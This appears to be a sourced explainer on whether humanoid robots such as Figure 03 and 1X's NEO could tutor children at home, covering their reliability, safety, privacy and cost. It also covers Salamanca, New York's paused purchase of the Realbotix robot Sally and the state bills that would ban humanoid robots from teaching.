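A humanoid robot could probably talk a child through a maths lesson at home today, because that takes only an AI tutor, a microphone and a loudspeaker. It is much harder for a robot to move around a house reliably, and safely enough to be left with a child, and neither Figure nor its best-known rivals have shown that their robots can. Families can't yet buy a Figure 03, the robot that walked into the East Room with Melania Trump. A rival company is taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid that may need help from a remote operator, while a tablet can run an AI tutor for a few hundred dollars a year.

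### What Figure 03 can do

Figure built the robot for housework. Figure's product page says it is 5 feet 8 inches tall, weighs 61 kg, carries up to 20 kg and walks at 1.2 metres a second. Its battery lasts five hours, which is long enough for a homework session. It recharges through its feet while standing on a charging stand, and could presumably keep talking as it charges. According to IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump Introduces Humanoid Robot at White House Summit*, Figure doesn't market it for education.

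The robot runs on Helix, an AI system that turns camera images and spoken instructions into movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers that work at different speeds. The slowest, System 2, interprets the scene and the instruction and sets a goal. System 1 uses that goal and signals from the cameras, fingertips and joints to set a target position for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 drives the motors 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot upright. Figure trained System 0 in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement.

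If a girl asked the robot to fetch her maths book from a shelf, System 2 would have to identify the book, System 1 would guide the walk and the reach, and System 0 would shift the robot's weight as its arm extended. None of the three layers tracks whether she can add fractions, so Plato would need separate tutoring software for that, which could use the robot's loudspeaker.

In Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, completing 61 actions without human help. Figure called the results "early". Its *Project Go-Big* also reports that Helix can follow a command such as "Walk to the kitchen table".

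### Was anyone steering it at the White House?

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that the robot was "fully autonomous" during its appearance, according to IBTimes UK. Kali Fontanilla's article for the Capital Research Center repeats the developer's claim that nobody was controlling the robot remotely. This is plausible, since the robot only had to cross a flat floor and speak briefly.

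But "autonomous" here means only that nobody was steering the robot. Its greeting, delivered in eleven languages at a White House event, was very likely prepared in advance. CNN described the walk as tentative and stiff, and contrasted it with a Russian humanoid that had recently fallen over at a technology summit in Moscow, but a robot that spent its evenings with a child would need to do much more than stay upright.

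People have good reason to ask whether humans are controlling these robots remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid, fell at a demonstration, and that its movement made some viewers suspect a human operator was taking off a virtual-reality headset. Nobody outside Tesla knew what had happened. At an earlier Tesla event, humans had apparently controlled some of the robots that served drinks and played games with guests, though the company hadn't advertised this.

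Adcock spoke of a fleet of Figure robots at BMW's factory in South Carolina, but BMW said one robot worked while another charged, according to 周 (2026) in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫*, a Chinese article that draws on a Forbes profile. A Figure promotional video from June 2026 shows four robots at a BMW plant, but BMW said only one of them did the work. Fortune (2025) had found similar discrepancies a year and a half before the profile. These discrepancies don't show that Adcock was wrong about the White House, but his word alone shouldn't settle the matter.

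### The test in 30 homes

The best evidence on housework comes from a test that Figure published on 17 September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had Figure 03 robots try to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Using Helix 2.5, a new version of Figure's software, the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%.

*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from Tencent's technology news desk (腾讯科技), explains that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task, with no partial credit. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robots had practised the same three chores elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding.

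Figure also tested a version that had the same training on the three chores but had not first learned from Index, the company's huge collection of videos of people doing things. That version succeeded only 9% of the time. Because Figure changed nothing else, the result suggests that robots can learn a lot about homes from videos of people.

For a family, though, a 56% success rate is poor. If each chore has a 56% chance of success and the chances are independent, the robot would complete all three on only about 18% of evenings. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, asks whether the company could reach 95% within a few more months. Even then, a robot that did three chores a day would fail about once a week. Some failures, such as a badly folded towel, would hardly matter, but one that required somebody to stop the robot would be serious if the only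 other person in the room were a seven-year-old.

Figure ran and scored the test itself. Adcock (2026) posted four hours of video from the homes. That is about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so the video is very unlikely to show them all unless Figure sped it up. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

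### When could a family have one?

Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November 2026, at a cost 90% below that of its predecessor, according to *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* (Koetsier, 2026). The company has also finished designing the next model, Figure 04. A thousand is a lot of humanoids to build in about a year, but it is only a twelfth of the yearly capacity Figure announced for its first production line. Most of the robots seem to have stayed at Figure. Adcock said in November that "well over a thousand" were on the company's campus, where 700 to 800 people work, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

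Adcock has said that Figure will start selling to consumers only once it has proved the robot safe and reliable, and that families would probably lease it. The company therefore has no paying households yet, and no retail price. Fontanilla gives no source for the figure of about $25,000. The 90% saving is in Figure's cost of building a robot, and the company may or may not pass it on to customers.

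Forecasts range from months to decades. In the same November interview, Adcock hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he wouldn't promise it. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, puts home chores 20 to 30 years away (Shao, 2026, *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*). Both men have robots to sell. They may also have different achievements in mind, since a robot could do chores in an unfamiliar house for an afternoon long before a family could rely on it every day. The jump from 9% to 56% makes Hurst's estimate look too long, but the remaining failures are probably harder to fix than the first ones were.

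The closest thing to a humanoid that a family can order is NEO, from 1X. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) lists its price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, with a refundable $200 deposit. 1X planned to begin American deliveries in 2026, with subscription deliveries later. NEO comes with "basic autonomy", and its owner can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

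Remote help makes sense for a robot that is stuck halfway through the laundry, but with a robot tutor, the family would be paying for a person to guide the lesson, and they could get that person on a video call without the robot. Tesla's Optimus is harder to judge. Elon Musk said in November 2026 that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and promised an authentic one from Tesla within a month or two.

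### Is it safe around children?

A Figure 03 weighs 61 kg, about three times as much as a typical six-year-old. Cutting the power usually makes a factory arm safe, but a walking robot needs power to balance and may fall on a small child if it loses it.

Figure has addressed some of the risks. It covered the robot in soft textiles, put foam where fingers might get pinched, and made it 9% lighter than Figure 02. But the foam does much less to protect people if the 61 kg robot falls. The battery has several layers of protection and meets UN 38.3, a standard for transporting lithium batteries and the only safety standard Figure named at the launch.

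Standards for balancing robots are still immature. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published safety requirements for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, in 2014, long before companies took orders for walking humanoids. It has since begun work on ISO 25785-1, which covers robots that must actively keep their balance, but only in industrial workplaces. Neither deals specifically with walking humanoids around small children. Factories can keep people away from the robot, as BMW did with barriers and partitions when Figure 02 worked at its plant. Salvador reports that the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts there in about 1,250 hours. A parent couldn't sensibly separate a child from a robot tutor in this way.

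The most serious allegations come from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, who sued the company in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". According to 周, Gruendel also alleges in the suit that Adcock asked in early 2025 what it would take to put robots into homes. Gruendel drew up a plan focused on detecting nearby objects and not hitting people or other living things, and says that Adcock stopped answering messages about it.

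Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will discredit his allegations in court. As of early December 2026, the allegations had not been tested at trial. Gruendel, as a dismissed employee, and Figure, which is raising billions of dollars, both have an interest in the outcome. The dispute over the plan predates the launch of Figure 03, so the company may have fixed some of what worried him. Outsiders can't tell without test results, such as how hard the arm can strike and how often the robot falls.

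Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told Forbes that he wouldn't have a humanoid near his grandchildren, according to 周. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks* discusses his warning that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do". The danger with Plato is that a father who hears it explain fractions well will also trust it to keep a toddler off the stairs.

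Even people who expect humanoids to do care work don't expect it immediately. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) imagines them carrying meals and laundry around homes for the elderly in 2036, but says this will remain fiction unless somebody solves the safety problem.

Much of the danger comes from strength that a tutor doesn't need. A robot needs powerful arms to lift 20 kg of washing, but it could point at a triangle with very weak ones. A light tabletop robot would be far safer and could give the same lesson.

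### What would it record?

Figure 03 has cameras in its head, another in each palm, and a microphone. It needs these sensors to work, for example to see and avoid a child. But Figure also designed the robot to send its recordings back to the company. A fast wireless link lets the whole fleet upload "terabytes of data" so that Helix can keep learning. At the link's stated top speed of 10 gigabits a second, one terabyte would take about 13 minutes to upload, though it would take much longer on most home internet connections.

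Figure has a strong motive to collect footage. Adcock has said that data and computing power are the main limits on bringing robots into every home, and the company pays people to film themselves doing chores. By November, 210,000 people in 112 countries were uploading videos every week. Those people choose when to film, but a boy doing homework beside a robot would be on camera whenever the robot was on, as would his sister and any visiting friends. The recording might include his mistakes, his outbursts and his parents arguing in the next room.

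At the launch, Figure didn't say which employees could watch recordings from a home, how long it would keep them, or whether a family could refuse to share them and still use the robot. With NEO, a remote expert could also watch. Salvador advises buyers to find out when an operator connects, what the robot records and how the company uses the recordings. Without those answers, a parent can't give meaningful consent under COPPA, the children's privacy law.

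A tablet also has a camera and a microphone, and its software can send recordings to a company. But it doesn't move around the house, and a family can put it in a drawer. An AI tutor can teach fractions with the camera off, while a walking robot needs its camera on to move safely through a home.

### What would it cost?

Melania Trump's argument that AI could give every child the tutoring that wealthy families buy depends largely on whether the AI comes in a robot or on a tablet.

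The comparison below uses 1X's prices for NEO because Figure has none. The other numbers are assumptions: a purchased robot lasts five years, a $300 tablet lasts three, an AI tutor costs $20 a month, and a human tutor charges $40 an hour. Eighty hours is two hours a week for 40 weeks, and 200 hours is an hour every school day.

| Kind of tutoring | 80 hours a year | 200 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
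| NEO, bought for $20,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| NEO, rented at $499 a month | $5,988 | $5,988 |
| AI tutor on a tablet | $340 | $340 |
| Human tutor | $3,200 | $8,000 |

The robot's cost figures leave out repairs, electricity and the tutoring software. A first-generation product may also not last five years. If NEO lasted only three, buying one would cost about $6,670 a year.

At two hours a week, the human tutor is cheaper than either robot. At an hour a day, a robot is cheaper than the tutor, at $20 to $30 an hour compared with $40, provided that it teaches as well and the child uses it that much. The tablet is always cheaper than the robots. It costs $1.70 an hour when used an hour a day, and it can run the same tutoring software. These conclusions don't depend much on the assumed prices. The AI subscription would have to cost more than $300 a month before the tablet became as expensive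 as the bought robot.

A family earning $30,000 would spend 13% of its income to buy the robot, 20% to rent one, or about 1% for the tablet. So the first lady's argument about fairness works for software but not for humanoids at today's prices. Even the software doesn't quite match the private tutor that the rich can hire, because a tutor also makes sure that the lesson happens.

A robot that also did housework would be easier to justify, because the family could attribute most of its price to the housework and treat the tutoring as an extra. But robots cannot yet do laundry reliably. Prices may fall. A $2,000 humanoid that lasted five years would cost $400 a year, close to the cost of the tablet, and the objection would then be more about safety and privacy than money.

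### Which parts of tutoring need a body?

Most of a tutor's work is talking, which doesn't require hands or legs. If the child works on paper, the tutor also needs a camera to see the page, and a tablet on a stand can provide one.

A tutor uses their hands in some lessons, perhaps to correct a five-year-old's grip on a pencil, show how to bow a violin or help set up a chemistry experiment. Figure has shown its robot pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe and unscrewing a bottle cap, so helping with the experiment is plausible. Guiding a child's fingers would be harder, because the robot would have to touch the child gently every time.

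Legs would help a robot teacher mainly in finding a pupil who is avoiding a lesson. To follow a reluctant ten-year-old upstairs, the robot would have to climb the stairs safely, and then it could only ask the child to come back. A parent could do the same for free, if one is home at homework time.

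## What happened when an American school bought a humanoid robot?

In June 2026 the school board of Salamanca, a small city in western New York, agreed to buy a humanoid robot called Sally and a matching AI tutor for students' laptops. After complaints from parents, teachers and the state's education commissioner, the district put the plan on hold on 24 July. No class had met the robot by then, so nobody found out whether it could teach. Legislators responded with a bill that would ban humanoid teachers and tutors from New York's public schools.

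### The robot and the laptop tutor

The two products, both from Realbotix, cost $57,590, as Manno (2026) reports in *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First*. The robot, Sally, is a model that normally starts at $95,000. It would have silicone skin, long brown hair and a range of facial expressions, and would stay seated because its legs don't work. The other product, Optio, puts an animated avatar of the robot on a laptop.

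The district wanted Sally for its high-school AI and robotics courses, which use a curriculum from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Superintendent Mark Beehler gave an example in Marcelo's *An Upstate New York school district bought a $60K robot teacher* (2026): a student who had trouble programming an Arduino, a small circuit board, could ask Sally to explain it. Students would also learn to maintain and troubleshoot the robot. A teacher who lost their place in a lesson could ask Sally what came next.

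Optio would have done more of the tutoring. At any hour, students could have uploaded a photo of their homework for feedback, asked for a lesson on a subject they liked, or gotten a translation in more than 100 languages. Each student would have had a code so that Sally could continue a conversation in class that the student had started with the avatar.

In WKBW's *Salamanca Superintendent sets the record straight on AI-powered robot*, Beehler said that Sally "doesn't provide an answer" but helps the student get to one. The Turkish trial of chatbots showed that this is the safer design.

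Beehler planned to start slowly, with the robot in one classroom and the software open only to teachers and students in their last two years. But MeriTalk SLG reported that Realbotix's June announcement included plans to expand to about 500 high-school students that autumn.

Unlike Plato, the all-purpose home tutor that Melania Trump had described three months earlier, Sally would work in a school and help older teenagers with technology. Optio, which would tutor students at home in the evening, is closer to Plato but has no body. According to Manno, the purchase began when a former colleague of Beehler's met an investor at a dinner. It does not seem to have come from the White House.

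### The superintendent's case

Beehler argued mainly that his students were missing out on new technology. Most have to travel one or two hours to see it, he said, and the robot would "help level the playing field" and encourage them to keep studying robotics and AI. About 79% of the district's roughly 1,300 students are economically disadvantaged. State Senator George Borrello, who represents the area, added that the programme could offer tutoring to families who can't pay for it and show young people that they could have a career in technology without leaving the area.

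The tutoring argument is the same as the first lady's fairness argument, and it is a much stronger case for Optio than for Sally. The argument about access supports having a robot, since students need to see a machine to learn to maintain it. But they might learn more robotics by building simple robots than by looking after a finished one.

Beehler also thought that banning AI was futile, because "students will find a way around most rules". He preferred to give them a controlled system and teach them to use it properly. Ryan Schaaf, who teaches educational technology at Notre Dame of Maryland University, agreed that ignoring AI would put students at a disadvantage, but said teachers would have to monitor students' conversations with it. That would be difficult when students used Optio late at night.

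Salamanca City Central School District promised in its announcement, *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center*, that the robot would know only what the district had loaded into it and would otherwise reply, "I don't know". That promise is hard to reconcile with a tutor that translates 100 languages and makes up lessons to suit a student's interests. Such a tutor probably runs on a language model trained on a great deal of other material. Training it to admit ignorance would reduce false answers but couldn't rule them out.

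The plan's weakest point was that Beehler intended to judge the pilot mainly by what students and teachers thought of it. The Turkish pupils who used AI overestimated how well they had done, so favourable comments from Salamanca would have been weak evidence of learning.

### What would Sally know about a student?

The district said the system would not collect personally identifiable information, record audio or video, or send data to Realbotix. Lacey Pihlblad, president of the local teachers' association, was still worried about security, storage and recording, according to Humanoid Guide's *Realbotix school humanoid pilot draws New York backlash*. The state union, New York State United Teachers, asked in its *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026) how a code attached to a student's conversations could stay anonymous in such a small school.

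Realbotix answered that students would log in through the district's own systems, and that any information linked to them would stay encrypted and under the district's control. This is a reasonable answer about who holds the data, but it implies that the data can be linked to a student. That link is necessary because the software would alert administrators when somebody mentioned suicide or self-harm, and they would need to know who needed help. The district would also have had to follow federal law on school records.

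Beehler told the board on 21 July that the system had no internet connection, but a student at home can't reach a tutor without some kind of network. He may have meant only that the software couldn't search the web, which is a much weaker protection.

He answered the concern about screen time less fully. He acknowledged it and said that AI should support human connections, not replace them, but Optio would have added to the hours students already spent on laptops.

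### The link to a sex-doll company

In 2024 Realbotix, then called Tokens.com, bought the parent company of RealDoll, a maker of lifelike sex dolls. Melinda Person, the state union's president, said a robot from such a company "has no business in our classrooms".

Realbotix replied in a release that its holding company, Realbotix Corp., owns two separate businesses: Realbotix LLC, which makes the commercial robots, and Intima LLC, which owns 86% of RealDoll. The company said that the two share no staff, products or technology, and that it planned to separate their ownership through a merger in the second half of 2026. It also told the Associated Press that Sally was a new, "purpose-built educational unit" and not an altered doll.

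Even if all of this is true, a parent could still be uneasy, because under that structure the school's supplier and the doll maker belong to the same group. Beehler compared Sally to a computer, which can show either pornography or a church service. That comparison is relevant to fears that students would misuse the robot, but the complaint was about the supplier.

The company's other products matter more. Manno reports that Realbotix is best known for companion robots intended to relieve loneliness, and that its chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, has spoken of making robots and AI "indistinguishable from humans". Even if it sold off the doll maker, a business that is good at keeping lonely adults company might still be good at holding a teenager's attention, whether or not the teenager is learning.

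### A robot or a teaching assistant?

The state union asked why Salamanca hadn't spent the money on a human teaching assistant, who would come with "no additional annual fee". The claim about the fee is wrong, because an assistant has to be paid every year. The union puts Sally's software subscription at nearly $2,000 a year. If the robot lasted five years, it and Optio would cost about $13,500 a year, which would not pay for a full-time assistant.

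The assistant would still do far more. Person said that educators notice when students are struggling, and an assistant can walk across the room to a student who has stopped working. Zakiyah Shaakir-Ansari of the Alliance for Quality Education, which campaigns for public schools, told WKBW that families had every right to ask why the money wasn't going to teachers and counsellors. She also rejected the idea that critics didn't want their children to learn about technology.

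Beehler insisted that Sally would replace nobody. He was surely right about the pilot, which involved one seated robot in one classroom, but the union was thinking of later pilots. Realbotix had called Salamanca its "flagship deployment" and predicted that humanoids would become "standard tools".

### Objections on Seneca land

Salamanca lies entirely within a reservation of the Seneca Nation, and 32% of the district's students identify as American Indian or Alaska Native. Sierra Abrams, a parent, said the community already had environmental problems and that bringing AI into its schools contradicted "everything we believe". The district replied that Sally would use about as much electricity as a laptop and would not rely on massive data centres. This reply covers the electricity needed to run the robot, but not the energy used to train whatever model it uses.

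*Teachers Reject Humanoid Robot Classroom Trial* (Pandey, 2026) reports that other Native residents called the pilot "culturally tone deaf". Several linked their objection to historical trauma, according to Observatorio Global's *Robot from company that acquired sex doll maker to be introduced*. They were presumably thinking at least partly of the boarding schools that took Native children from their families and suppressed their languages. Promises about electricity or encryption don't address that objection, and to address it the district would have had to ask these families before it bought the robot.

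The union also criticised the decision to make the robot look like a fair-skinned young woman. But students at the school had helped design the robot and chose that look, as Gould (2026) notes in *Aborted plan for life-like robot in NY classroom alarms state teachers union*.

Residents disagreed about the robot. In WKBW's *Salamanca City Central School District puts robotic AI-teaching assistant on hold* (2026), Tina Nephew, who has three children in the district's schools, said the robot was "something new to try" and might be "really cool". Another parent, Makayla Eschbor, called it a waste of money and said she would look into homeschooling. Amanda Marcotte had feared that robots would make it easier for families to leave public schools, whereas Eschbor was considering leaving because the district had bought one.

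### The commissioner's letter and the pause

On 24 July Betty Rosa, the state education commissioner, wrote to Beehler that her department "remains concerned" about the effect of a humanoid robot in a high-school classroom. District officials had met her staff that week and had assured her that Sally would have no part in classroom instruction, but a recent presentation to the school board had described the robot as a "tutoring platform". Beehler had told WKBW four days earlier that Sally would act "sort of as a tutor". Rosa said the department would monitor the project for legal, instructional, safety and privacy problems.

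*Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (Manno, 2026) reports that the district announced the pause hours later. The district said it was working with the state on stronger privacy agreements and would continue to consult the community. Kiguel said that Realbotix respected any decision the school made. On the same day, Linda McMahon was encouraging schools to experiment with humanoid assistants.

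The state union thanked Rosa in its letter of 26 July but thought the district had paused for too narrow a reason. It argued that privacy paperwork can't settle whether a machine that mimics a person belongs in front of children. It wanted enforceable statewide rules for AI in schools, with stricter ones for humanoids, so that districts would have to answer questions before signing a purchase order. The union asked some questions in jest, such as whether Sally would chase a runaway student "at her top speed of zero miles per hour". Its serious questions included who would be accountable for a wrong answer and whether any child psychologist had reviewed the robot.

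Person said in Whittaker (2026), *Salamanca pauses use of educational robot*, that no state law or policy had stopped Sally, "because none exists". New York has no law or policy on humanoid robots, but it does have a student-data law, which the union's letter cites, and the district gave privacy agreements as a reason for the pause.

The letter also highlighted S9051-B, a bill on AI companions that the state Senate had passed 60–0, with Borrello voting in favour. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill covers companions that give ongoing, adaptive responses. With users under 18, these companions could not suggest that they are human or claim a personal relationship or a position of authority. The union says they also could not draw on earlier sessions. In late July the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, and it would take effect on 1 January 2027.

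If the bill applied to tutors, it might prohibit a robot from greeting students by mentioning yesterday's conversation, a feature Kiguel had advertised. A tutor needs to remember that a girl finds programming loops difficult, so a regulator would have to distinguish that from remembering that she is lonely.

The district has apparently not announced a restart as of early December 2026. The state education department said in July that it was preparing AI guidance for all schools, but that only the legislature could change the law.

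### What would Assembly Bill A11693 ban?

Assembly member Carrie Woerner introduced the bill on 2 September 2026. Its text matches New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10671* (2026), which Senators Shelley Mayer, Kristen Gonzalez and Rachel May had introduced five days after the pause. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A11693* (2026) has five main provisions:

1. A humanoid robot is a physical robotic device that simulates "human appearance, expression, movement, voice, or social interaction", by design or in its marketing, and uses AI to respond to people.
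2. "Instructional capacity" means leading or assisting classroom instruction, tutoring or supporting students alone or in small groups, assessing their work, or doing any other instructional job that normally belongs to a teacher, teaching assistant or other licensed employee.
3. Every school district, charter school and board of cooperative educational services (a regional body that runs shared programmes for several districts) must adopt a written policy on humanoid robots.
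4. That policy must prohibit AI humanoids in an instructional capacity.
5. The law takes effect on the ninetieth day after enactment.

The word "or" makes the first definition very broad, so a robot that looks like a cartoon owl could count as humanoid if it spoke in a human voice. The second definition settles the confusion Rosa noticed, because tutoring would count as instruction. Sally wouldn't be allowed to explain an Arduino board to a student who asked, but a class could still take Sally apart to see how it works.

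The bill's title also names "artificial intelligence avatars", but its provisions cover only physical devices, so Salamanca could keep using Optio, with Sally's face on the screen, for most of the tutoring it had planned. Mayer objects to AI "designed to mimic empathy, conversation, and companionship" (Whittaker, 2026, *Bans on robot teachers introduced*), and an avatar can mimic these as well as a robot can. She also worries that young children may confuse artificial relationships with real ones, but the students in Salamanca's pilot would have been about 16 to 18.

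The bill wouldn't affect the home use that Melania Trump described, so a family could still buy a robot tutor. It is less clear whether a district could lend students robots to take home, since the required policy concerns robots "in schools". Private schools are exempt. A humanoid could still monitor the cafeteria, because that isn't instruction. The bill sets no penalty for a school that ignores it.

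The bill also has no exception for research. Gonzalez said that schools should adopt only technology backed by evidence, and that no research exists on how AI-powered robots affect children's social and emotional development, according to Humanoid Guide's *New York bill would ban AI humanoid school robots from teaching*. The second claim goes too far, since the review by Zhang and colleagues included robots with generative AI, but hardly any research has used a life-size robot like Sally. Kiguel called the ban "premature" for much the same reason, that too little is known yet. A careful trial could provide evidence, but the bill would prevent public schools in New York from holding one.

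Assembly member Yudelka Tapia's rival bill, *An Act to amend the education law, in relation to human-led instruction* (New York State Assembly, 2026), is stricter in most respects. It would bar both public and private schools from even buying or leasing a humanoid for teaching spaces, except for uses such as robotics courses and demonstrations, and the robot still couldn't teach in those. Chatbots and avatars could only supplement a certified educator who directly supervised them, which would rule out Optio's late-night help.

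Tapia would also ban school AI from collecting data about emotions or keeping students' conversations after a session. Those rules would protect privacy, but deleting every conversation would make it much harder to base tutoring on a student's mistakes from the previous week.

None of these bills appears to have left committee by early December. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of the year, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them in January.

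### Other laws and other schools

California, by contrast, has a law, AB 2148, that ensures humans, not AI, teach from kindergarten to twelfth grade, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students* (2026). The original bill would also have stopped schools and colleges from requiring staff to use educational technology. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version quotes the Small School Districts Association, which feared "sweeping restrictions" on tools that schools depend on. Legislators then narrowed the bill to cover only the replacement of staff.

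California's law protects teachers from being replaced by any machine, while the Woerner and Mayer bill bans one kind of machine. A California district could probably still put a Sally beside a teacher. A New York district couldn't under the bill, but it could leave a class to a chatbot unless another rule prevented it. Teachers who fear for their jobs would get more protection from California's law.

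Salamanca wasn't the first American school to buy humanoids. Marcelo reports that a charter school in San Diego introduced two in 2025, which it bought from the British company Engineered Arts for $500,000.

A high school in Kiryat Bialik, Israel, has used a small French-made robot called Buddy in technology courses and in classes for children with special needs. The Media Line's *Teaching-Support Robot Joins Classrooms at Israel Sci-Tech School in Kiryat Bialik* describes it moving between desks, answering questions and prompting students to take short movement breaks. No school abroad appears to have published learning results from a trial of a lifelike, life-size humanoid. The English course in Iran measured vocabulary, but it used a small robot.
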